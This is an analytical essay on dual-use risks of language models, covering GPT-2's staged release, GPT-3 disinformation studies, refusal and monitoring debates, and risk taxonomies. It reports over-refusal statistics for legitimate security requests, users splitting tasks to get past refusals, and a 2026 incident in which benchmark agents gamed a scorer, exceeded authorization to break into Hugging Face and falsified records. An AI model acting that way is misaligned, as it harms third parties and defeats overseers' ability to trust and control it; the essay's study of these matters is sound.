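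Other critics worried about the effect on open research. Vanya Cohen, a former Brown University student who had helped recreate GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Cohen argued that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own output.

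OpenAI's defenders saw the release as practice for more powerful systems. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group OpenAI belonged to, called it "a useful experiment". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, argued that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging the release of such an easily copied model did little good but might set a useful precedent.

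The critics were mostly right about GPT-2. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Cohen's group published its version that month. By November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to complete the test case. The full release led to no known wave of disinformation. In September 2021 Micah Musser, an analyst at Georgetown University, still could not say whether any real campaign had used a language model, according to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021).

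The harm to research was probably smaller than Cohen feared. In May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each of the four versions, so outsiders could train detectors without the models. But most of them could not fine-tune the larger versions and see how well their output evaded detection, which was the harder problem.

The case for a rehearsal also holds up fairly well, because other developers copied the method. The makers of GROVER and the company AI21 held back their larger models in 2019. But a staged release only works if the weights stay private between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Partners who test a model early may also avoid publishing unflattering results for fear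 of losing access, so *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral board choose who gets it.

People who had worked on GPT-2's release later disagreed about its lesson. In a 2024 essay, Clark compared the decision to a financial trade in which the idea is right but the timing is hard to judge (quoted in Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison notes that by then anyone could train a comparable model for about $20. In March 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had left the company, replied that the release had been gradual, with lessons shared at each step, and that none of it had assumed a leap (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

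The 2019 announcement supports Brundage, since the worries it stated were fake news, impersonation and spam. Clark did talk that year about practising for human-level AI, but people can practise for something that arrives gradually. Brundage objected more to the burden of proof in OpenAI's new account, which implied that a developer should keep releasing models unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. GPT-2 is a poor argument for such a rule, because the delay, though it turned out to be unnecessary, lasted only nine months, whereas a developer who wrongly publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back.

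### What researchers expected of GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time it did not release the weights and offered only hosted access. Two of the CTEC researchers, McGuffie and Newhouse, repeated their work on extremism with GPT-3 and published the results in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020).

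The biggest change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was that imitating extremist writing took less effort. CTEC had collected many manifestos by white supremacist killers and trained GPT-2 on them for 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer. The resulting model wrote everything in the tone of a manifesto, and CTEC could not easily convert it to another ideology. With GPT-3, a few examples in the prompt were enough. When McGuffie and Newhouse asked it neutral questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory, it gave neutral and mostly factual answers. When they put three conspiratorial answers before the same questions in the prompt, it replied like a believer. It could also imitate forum discussions and write extremist comments in Russian. The published samples came from the first or second attempt, so the researchers had not searched for unusually good ones.

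McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's safeguards strong. They worried mainly that somebody would build a copy without them, which they thought extremists would probably succeed in using with little experimentation. They had good evidence that extremist text would be easy to produce, but it was less clear whether the text would radicalise anyone. They looked for features that earlier research had linked to radicalisation, such as a strong group identity, but did not survey any readers and recommended that somebody do so. Extremist groups may also have had enough text already.

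*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 report by Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. A person often wrote the prompts and chose among the results.

| Task | How GPT-3 did |
|---|---|
| Writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human help |
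| Turning a headline into a medium-length story | Did well, and consistently so after fine-tuning |
| Rewriting a news article from a different viewpoint | Did reasonably well in a small study |
| Inventing material for a conspiracy theory | Easily copied QAnon's style; the effect on followers is unknown |
| Targeting particular groups with divisive messages | Produced credible messages within minutes, with human help |
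| Changing people's political views | Shifted survey answers, with human help |

For the last task, the researchers surveyed 1,171 Americans, according to IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*. The share opposed to sanctions on China doubled after people read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected. That is a large effect for so little text, but Musser, who worked on the study, said that nobody knew how long it would last. The effect may also be weaker on social media, where people mostly scroll past messages that they would read in a survey.

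The survey did not show whether human propagandists would have done better. A later experiment, summarised by Stanford HAI (2024), compared six articles from real covert foreign campaigns with articles GPT-3 wrote on the same topics. American readers found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive.

Buchanan and colleagues regarded their results as a low estimate of what a determined government could do, but claimed only the "plausibility—but not inevitability" of automated campaigns. According to Axios's *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), they wrote that no existing system could replace all of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 US election. The danger was that a small staff could produce far more with such a system. Some press coverage was less cautious, and The Next Web complained in *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’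 is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) about headlines claiming that GPT-3 could now dupe people.

### What OpenAI caught

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* compares the misuse of GPT-3 that OpenAI had feared with the misuse it had found. OpenAI published it in March 2022, and Brundage was again the first author.

OpenAI had designed its rules and detection systems mainly for the dangers that its own and outside research had suggested, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model that writes computer code. It then detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, some of which it had not thought of and others that were more common than it had expected. It gave the examples of spam that promoted dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

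As a safeguard, OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's output, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of longer texts then indicated that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that the greater danger might instead be short posts that amplify misleading content or draw people to it. This fit CSET's finding that GPT-3 did best at short messages, whereas the credibility surveys of GPT-2 had used news stories.

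The company admitted other mistakes. It had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It had also been slow to act on some misuse because it had no clear policy for it. Standard academic benchmarks often did not cover the kinds of misuse it saw in practice.

The experts anticipated spam but gave it too little weight. OpenAI had listed it in its 2019 announcement, and its staff had seen people discussing it on forums. But most of the early research, including the Cornell, CTEC and CSET studies, was about propaganda. So was the workshop that OpenAI had recently helped to organise, which led to Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. The 2016 election was recent, and an attack on democracy is more alarming than spam. However,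 spammers already had a business that depended on cheap text, so applying the 2018 report's argument about cheaper attacks to GPT-3 might well have put spam near the top of the list of concerns.

Racist role-play would have been harder to predict in this way, because it brings no obvious profit or political gain. If the user keeps the text private, it may not even be misuse in the sense of deliberately harming others. But OpenAI was enforcing its own content rules, which covered more than deliberate harm, so its hundreds of actors probably included both people trying to hurt or cheat someone and people writing repellent fiction.

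The comparison covers only how often each kind of misuse occurred. A single state campaign could do more damage than a hundred sellers of fake medicine, so OpenAI may still have been right to worry most about influence operations.

OpenAI did not break down the hundreds of cases by type, define an "actor", or estimate how many it had missed. Without the total number of users, we cannot tell whether misuse was common or rare. The detection systems might also have distorted the picture, though it is hard to say in which direction. OpenAI had built them largely to find political content, yet they found a striking amount of other misuse. However, spam is repetitive and racist language is easy to filter for, while a covert political post can look like an ordinary opinion. Skilled propagandists may have escaped notice, and companies did later catch influence operations using their models.

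The people OpenAI could observe were also an unusual group. Until shortly before the retrospective appeared, customers had to join a waiting list and OpenAI reviewed what they planned to build, which must have discouraged some people with bad intentions. The company's records left out anyone who ran GPT-2 or a model of their own. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in concluding that releasing a model to customers and watching them teaches more about misuse than research alone. That may well be true, but outsiders could not check it. The company said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

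## What changes when one model can do almost anything?

OpenAI's customers misused GPT-3 for purposes as different as racist role-play and spam for dubious medicines, without having to build a new system for either. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had mostly assumed that each kind of crime would need its own AI tool, and so could spread only as fast as people could build or obtain that tool. A general-purpose model often already has the ability a crime requires.

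### Abilities that nobody built

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues at Stanford University, explains the change through emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training instead of explicit design, and homogenisation means that more and more applications share the same methods. Both had been growing for decades. The machine learning programs of the 1990s learned tasks from examples, but for harder tasks experts still had to choose which features of a text or picture the program should consider. From about 2010, deep neural networks found useful features by themselves, and one type of network could serve many applications. With foundation models, whole abilities emerge from training, and the applications share the model itself.

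"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" gives in-context learning as its main example of an emergent ability. In-context learning is picking up a task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. GPT-3 could do this, although nobody had specifically trained it to do so or expected that it would.

Models gain harmful abilities in the same way. A model that learns from manuals, bug reports, scientific papers and sales letters becomes better at programming, chemistry and persuasion, and has no separate malware component that the developer could leave out. Developers can hardly filter out the ability to write working code, since customers pay for it. They also may not know what a model can do until somebody tries it. The 2018 advice to forecast AI one task at a time is less useful when one training run improves performance on a huge number of tasks, including some nobody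 has thought to test.

### A new use for the price of a prompt

Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but people who misuse it do not pay for that training. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of what happens when many AI systems share components, points out that developers must use a foundation model repeatedly to justify its cost. They therefore have good reason to sell access widely and cheaply, and fraudsters can buy it at the same price as everyone else.

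Suppose a gang wants software to write scam messages, translate them, build fake websites, sort the replies and answer victims. If a single-purpose tool for each job costs 20,000 dollars to build, the gang needs 100,000 dollars and a good engineer. With a general-purpose model, it needs a subscription and five sets of instructions. It can also try a sixth idea in an afternoon and drop it if it fails, whereas few criminals would pay to build a tool for an idea that might not work. This probably explains some of the variety OpenAI saw in the misuse of GPT-3.

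Until at least late 2025, easily adapted models seem to have made existing schemes more efficient more often than they produced new ones. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes groups that repeatedly added AI to their existing methods rather than designing new operations around it. But OpenAI could see only what these groups did on its own service, and models have become much more capable since.

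### One flaw in many products

By 2021, developers were building almost all leading language systems by adapting a few foundation models, such as BERT and T5. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every adapted system would inherit the original model's flaws. They were thinking mainly of bias, but the same reasoning applies to safeguards. If a type of request gets past a model's refusal training, it may also work in a homework helper and a customer-service assistant built on that model, unless those products have their own filters.

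Defenders also benefit when many products rely on the same model, because a developer who corrects a hosted model can protect all of those products at once. The developer cannot do this for copies that people have downloaded.

Switching to a different model may not avoid a shared flaw. *Picking on the Same Person* found that sharing training data appeared to make systems fail more uniformly, and many foundation models learn from the same public internet. But the study was about unfair outcomes for people judged by such systems, so it is only weak evidence about safeguards.

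### The misuse forecast of 2021

In the Stanford report's chapter on misuse, Antoine Bosselut, Shelby Grossman and Ben Newman define misuse as using a model for what it was made to do, such as generating language, but in order to cause harm. This excludes bias, which can do harm without bad intentions, and attacks that exploit a model's vulnerabilities. They predicted that foundation models would make harmful content higher in quality, cheaper to produce and more personalized.

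A government that wanted to deceive a foreign population often had to hire native speakers, who might expose the operation. A model could write fluently in many languages without that risk. It would also save money, because a few editors correcting its mistakes could replace a large staff of writers. One Russian operation aimed at Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and people in Russia later paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article. Russian propagandists also repackaged the same messages about Syria for Black Lives Matter activists and for Texas secessionists, which was slow and expensive. A model could tailor messages to any number of audiences, or to a single victim of harassment or extortion.

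The chapter gives individual victims more attention than the 2018 forecast did. It cites Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist who left public life for months after somebody put her face into a pornographic video. The chapter's two main examples, manipulation and harassment, involve content for people to read or watch rather than computer code, although the Stanford report mentions elsewhere that GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, already ran on a foundation model.

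Bosselut, Grossman and Newman also expected foundation models to become strong detectors of harmful content, and they foresaw an arms race between generators and detectors. They thought most people who misused a model would lack the money to train one and would rely on a larger company's system, which the company could monitor for misuse. Groups rich enough to build their own would face fewer controls. This division, sensible in 2021, leaves out people who download a capable model that somebody else paid to train.

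### Why a request seldom reveals its purpose

A company that monitors for misuse has to judge its users' requests, but the same request could often serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. OpenAI calls such requests the "gray zone" and gives the examples of translating a text, modifying code and creating a website. It found that a meaningful share of hostile groups' activity fell into this zone.

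Users can also split a harmful task into harmless parts. In the hacking cases OpenAI described, its models refused plainly malicious requests, so the operators asked for ordinary-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. In one cluster of accounts, each seemed to handle a separate technical job. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of relying on single prompts.

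Asking people why they want something doesn't help much, because malicious users can claim to be security researchers. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests basing refusals on the technical content of a request. But attackers and defenders often need the same content, so a strict rule blocks both.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues found in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) that models already refuse a fair number of defenders' requests. They collected 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of them. The rate was 30.5 percent for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent for the rest. It reached 43.8 percent for requests about hardening (making a system more difficult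 to attack).

Students who said they were authorised were refused 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for those who did not. When the researchers rewrote the refused prompts without the claim of authority, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell to 13.7 percent. The claim itself therefore seems to have triggered many of the refusals, perhaps because attackers often falsely claim authorisation.

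The study included no prompts from attackers, so it measures how much refusals hinder defenders but not how much harm they prevent. It also counted vague advice as a refusal, so its overall refusal rate is somewhat higher than it would be if only flat refusals counted.

Newer models have the same difficulty. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its staff tried to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the safeguards of leading hosted models blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

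### Is safety a property of the model?

Some researchers conclude that developers are wrong to look for safety in the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email made malicious by its attachment or the web page it links to. The model never receives either one, so the only way to make it refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

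Even perfectly reliable refusals would not help if nobody has to ask for anything forbidden. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, where most of an attacker's questions would be about general biology. They also apply it to disinformation, citing research that found true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could make good use of a model that wrote only the truth. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

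They would put most defences where the attacks arrive, using tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Red-teaming would then serve mainly to warn defenders about what attackers will soon be able to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user does with them. They first included intimate images made without consent, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. A developer may still reasonably block all nude images, because this inconveniences honest users far less than blocking all emails would. The correction improves their argument because it shifts the question from what safety is to how much harm results from blocking too much or too little.

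Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes elsewhere, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. They disagree less than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also say that refusal training has some use.

Refusals can be useful even if they stop only some criminals. To split a harmful task into innocent parts, a person has to know what the parts are and how to combine them. OpenAI noted that many of one malware developer's requests required deep knowledge of the Windows operating system. Refusals therefore probably hinder novices most, though a different model without safeguards might give them the plan they lack.

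Monitoring makes misuse harder still, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that monitoring is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes compare them with an attack that has already happened. The prospect of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter people. However, criminals can move to another provider, and OpenAI increasingly found groups that used several companies' models.

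Making disinformation slightly more expensive to write may not stop many campaigns either. Kapoor and colleagues, reviewing an earlier analysis of AI-written disinformation, thought that running fake accounts and evading moderators probably costs much more than writing the posts.

The argument that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse is weaker for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot that writes one email has no access to the page behind the link, but an agent that carries out a whole fraud has to build the page, send the email and collect the stolen details, so it has much more information on which to base a refusal. The user can still lie to it, for instance by calling the operation an authorised test, so the extra context makes refusals better informed but not reliable.

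### Where someone can stop misuse

The developer of a hosted model can keep acting against misuse after release, and can warn other companies about the accounts it closes. With open weights, the developer can act only before publication, by choosing the training data and training the model to refuse harmful requests. After that, stopping misuse depends on whoever runs the model and on defences outside the model.

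How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework and found that the marginal risk of open models was low for finding software flaws automatically but substantial for making intimate images without consent. The software estimate dates from early 2024, when models were much worse at this work, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

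Open weights also help some defenders. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, which keeps stolen credentials off outside servers. The company's business is sharing such models, but the advice seems sound. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

A provider can also relax its safeguards for defenders it has checked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's report on the break-in, mentions that OpenAI's cybersecurity filters obstructed the investigators too, until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. Such exceptions work well if defenders can prove who they are in time, which is harder for a small company in the middle of an attack.

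### Repairing a flaw or exploiting it

A hypothetical single-purpose tool from 2018, trained on past bugs, could mark suspicious lines of code in a program that processes uploaded files, but do nothing else. A programmer would still have had to check whether the security flaw was real and fix it, and a criminal with the same tool would have needed similar expertise to use the flaw to break in. A coding agent in 2026 can find and confirm the flaw, then fix it for the programmer or exploit it for the criminal.

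| Step | To repair the flaw | To exploit it | 2018 tool | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find suspicious code | Same work | Same work | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger the flaw on a test copy | Same work | Same work | No | Yes |
| Write new code | A correction | A program that uses the flaw | No | Yes |
| Apply it | Update one's own system | Enter someone else's system | No | Yes |

The agent does the same work for both users until the third step. A filter that blocked the second step would hinder criminals, but it would also keep honest programmers from telling a real flaw from a false alarm. Even writing a program that exploits the flaw can be legitimate, because companies hire testers to attack their systems.

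OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in describes both uses. OpenAI's agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI then reported the flaws to the maker, JFrog, and helped reproduce them and check the fixes. It also used its models to look for further weaknesses in its critical systems.

### Harm without a malicious user

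Nobody had told those agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to find out the most the models could do. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sold to the public.

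OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without unrestricted internet access. But an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tests were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given those tests began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them found one another through Artifactory and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success. But they had read a paper about the tests and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the codes, so instead of simply submitting them, they spent days trying to get past that check by deception. OpenAI was not running the check, and the codes alone would have earned full marks.

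The search for information about the scorer led to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that people had left exposed online, and the next day agents got into the company's systems through flaws in how it handled datasets. About 700 agents joined in. OpenAI found they went from running code on a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

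METR used software to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining at the busiest time. Of the 100 agents, 97 mentioned the scorer, 89 mentioned task solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Many acknowledged that they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

These counts are rough because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. METR could not rule out that the model, which had taken part in the attack, misled them. The main events are more certain, since Hugging Face and OpenAI had independently identified some of the same stolen credentials.

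The break-in was not misuse in the usual sense, because no user intended to harm Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues had left accidents to AI safety researchers, and the Stanford definition also requires an intention to cause harm. But it was an unusual accident, because the agents stole data and, in about 7 percent of the transcripts, had falsified parts of the record, though only in small tests. In a summary of the investigation under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were usually trying to deceive the scorer.

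Hugging Face could not tell the difference from the outside. It had reported the intrusion, which looked like a crime, to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, and suspected that the attacker was using either a hosted model whose safeguards had been defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model.

The distinction still matters for prevention. Account bans and the threat of prosecution work on people with bad intentions, but here the user was the developer itself. Limits on what an agent can do help whatever the cause. METR thought the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Human attention might also have helped. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in an earlier run of the same tests, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it.

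## How have the lists of dual-use risks changed?

The 2018 forecast covered only deliberate attacks, which it divided by target into digital, physical and political ones, so the break-in at Hugging Face would have fallen outside it. Researchers, lawmakers and companies have since drawn up many other lists. Some classify risks by type of harm, others by the attacker's tactic or by what a model can do. This choice affects which dangers stand out.

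An imaginary scam helps to compare the lists. A fraudster has a chatbot write to an elderly woman as her grandson, ask for money to replace a lost phone, and answer her replies until she pays. In 2018 this would have counted as a digital attack, alongside malware and data poisoning. That grouping makes sense to someone who runs a mail server, even though the fraudster deceives the woman and never has to break into her computer.

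### Observed and anticipated risks

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) was an early list for language models, written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. It described 21 risks in six areas. Only four were malicious uses: disinformation, fraud, writing code for cyberattacks or weapons, and surveillance and censorship. The other five areas included discrimination, leaks of private information and environmental damage.

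The risk areas differ partly in how the harm arises. A false medical claim counts as misinformation if the model makes it by mistake, and as malicious use if somebody has the model write it to deceive. The patient may suffer equally in both cases, but better training data would help only with the mistakes.

Weidinger and colleagues also labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", and in 2021 they labelled all four malicious uses "anticipated". They did not expect language models to save scammers much on bulk email, which already cost almost nothing to send. But in most scams, a human took over from the automated opening once the victim replied. A model that could keep up the conversation might identify gullible people before the fraudster had spent any time on them. Their invented example, a message from a supposed relative about a shared birthday present, closely resembles the grandson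 scam.

*Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version, moved disinformation to "observed" and left the other three risks as anticipated. The evidence had hardly changed. Both versions cite a student who used GPT-3 to write a fake blog post that reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. The 2022 version counted a risk as "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, so a demonstration was enough. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, the student had shown that the misuse was plausible, and perhaps that the model did it well, but not that propagandists were doing it. OpenAI had by then reported real spam for dubious medicines, probably too late for the paper to take into account.

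Both versions leave out models that combine text with images, so they don't cover faked nude pictures. Neither version's section on malicious use discusses biological weapons. The 2022 version drops the 2021 version's mention of code for autonomous weapons.

### Seven categories from biology

Grinbaum and Adomaitis asked whether work on language models should count as dual-use research of concern. They took the seven kinds of result that a US biosecurity advisory board had listed in 2007 as making a biological experiment worrying, and reworded each one for generative AI.

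| Worry about a pathogen | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| It does more harm | More persuasive disinformation and stronger cyberattacks |
| It defeats immunity | Watermarks and fact-checking fall behind the models |
| It resists treatment or escapes detection | Unpredictable behaviour that nobody can reliably control |
| It spreads more easily | Disguised malicious code, and text that appears faster than people can check it |
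| It infects new hosts | Cheap models that more people can misuse |
| Its hosts become more susceptible | People rely more on AI and trust information less |
| It is new, or back from extinction | New kinds of harm, including automated phishing |

Phishing appears under both the fifth and the seventh worry, so the grandson scam fits in at least two places. The strength of this classification is that it raises questions about the victim's side, such as why the woman believes the message and whether any defence could have warned her. A list of attacks easily leaves these questions out.

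However, the analogy is loose in places. A pathogen's host range is the set of species it can infect, but its counterpart in the table is about who can carry out an attack. The categories are also too broad. In biology they were meant to pick out a few experiments, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on large language models in general fits them.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also acknowledged practical problems with treating the models as research of concern. The biological rules work mainly through government funding, but private companies pay for most of the leading models. The American guidelines also asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", which gave them little practical guidance. Grinbaum and Adomaitis still saw political value in the idea, because it would acknowledge how much the models affect society.

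### A list built from news reports

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, based *Generative AI Misuse* on reported cases. They used software that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and also searched by hand. They found 191 cases in media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. For each case they recorded the tactics and, where the report gave enough information, the likely goal.

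| Tactic | Times recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 55 | 22% |
| Producing or spreading content in bulk | 34 | 14% |
| Running invented personas | 31 | 12% |
| Faking evidence, such as documents or events | 29 | 12% |
| Making sexual images of adults without consent | 22 | 9% |
| Altering or using someone's likeness | 20 | 8% |
| Infringing intellectual property | 11 | 4% |
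| Making sexual images of children | 9 | 4% |
| Tailoring content to a target | 5 | 2% |
| Counterfeiting a work or brand | 3 | 1% |
| Attacking an AI system itself | 30 | 12% |

The percentages for tactics are shares of the 249 recorded tactics, not of the 191 cases, because one case could involve several tactics. Marchal and colleagues report that 27 percent of cases aimed to influence opinion and 18 percent were scams, but these are also shares of the 249 tactics. A political campaign that used three tactics is counted three times.

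Most of this misuse required little technical skill. Of the 30 recorded attacks on AI systems, 28 came from research demonstrations, although real attackers may have avoided publicity.

In this scheme, the grandson scam is mainly impersonation, like the automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice before a primary election in New Hampshire. Grouping them is useful because a way of verifying who is speaking could help against both. But classifying scams by tactic leaves out how much the victim lost. Written scams are also hard to find in the data. Of the 45 tactics recorded for scams, 22 were impersonation, usually using audio or video, and only two were tailored content. Reporters probably find a cloned voice more newsworthy than a well-written email.

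Marchal and colleagues also included uses that broke no rules and were not obviously malicious. In one case, activists recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress to act on guns. This is not clearly misuse, because the activists were not trying to harm anyone, though it may be distasteful and dead people cannot consent.

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers and arranged 14 categories of risk by their effects on individuals, society and the natural world. It argued that governments were paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to documented harms, which often fall hardest on marginalised people.

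The news reports give this objection some support. Only three of the 249 tactics were used for cyberattacks, and building weapons does not appear among the goals. But we cannot learn much about a rare disaster from a collection of past cases, since the collection would contain none until one had happened.

### Dangerous models in law

Lawmakers took a different approach and tried to define which models were dangerous. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the legal term "dual-use foundation model". It meant a model that:

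- learned from broad data, generally without human labelling;
- had at least tens of billions of parameters;
- worked in a wide range of contexts;
- performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because safeguards often fail.

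There were no agreed tests for these abilities, so the order temporarily used the amount of computation used in training as a substitute. Developers had to report on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Their reports had to cover how they protected the weights and what red-teaming had found. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

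The European Union's AI Act has a similar category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It covers the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely through the European market and society. The law presumes that a model belongs in the category if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

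A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

A compute threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the figure before anyone has tested the model. But it is a poor guide to many kinds of misuse. A model far below either threshold could write the grandson's messages, and image generators that make fake nudes can also be much smaller.

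The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that developers who sign it must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. Harmful manipulation concerns large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so deceiving one ordinary person falls outside it. Fraud is not on the list by name, but deceiving a million people might count as harmful manipulation. The American order did not list manipulation among its examples.

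*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros. The EU's code of practice also requires developers to decide who oversees each risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026).

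In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes the wider changes, which restrict intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child abuse material but delay some of the Act's other requirements. Banning this use addresses the harm better than a compute threshold would, because these apps are dangerous even when their models are small.

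### The lists of 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) sorts risks by source into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. It divides malicious use into AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. The grandson scam belongs under criminal activity, although the chatbot is also manipulating the woman.

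This overlap is common. The March 2026 version of *The AI risk repository* sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 subdomains. One of the three subdomains for misuse combines fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery with plagiarism by students. These all give someone an advantage over another person or humiliate that person, but they have little else in common.

The 74 frameworks covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, so a risk's absence from one list is weak evidence that the list's compilers thought it unimportant. The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates evidence and severity separately. It describes the evidence on catastrophic risks as coming mainly from capability tests and expert judgment, with limited real-world exposure, but rates the potential consequences as severe. Separate ratings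 help keep readers from mistaking a serious possibility for a common event.

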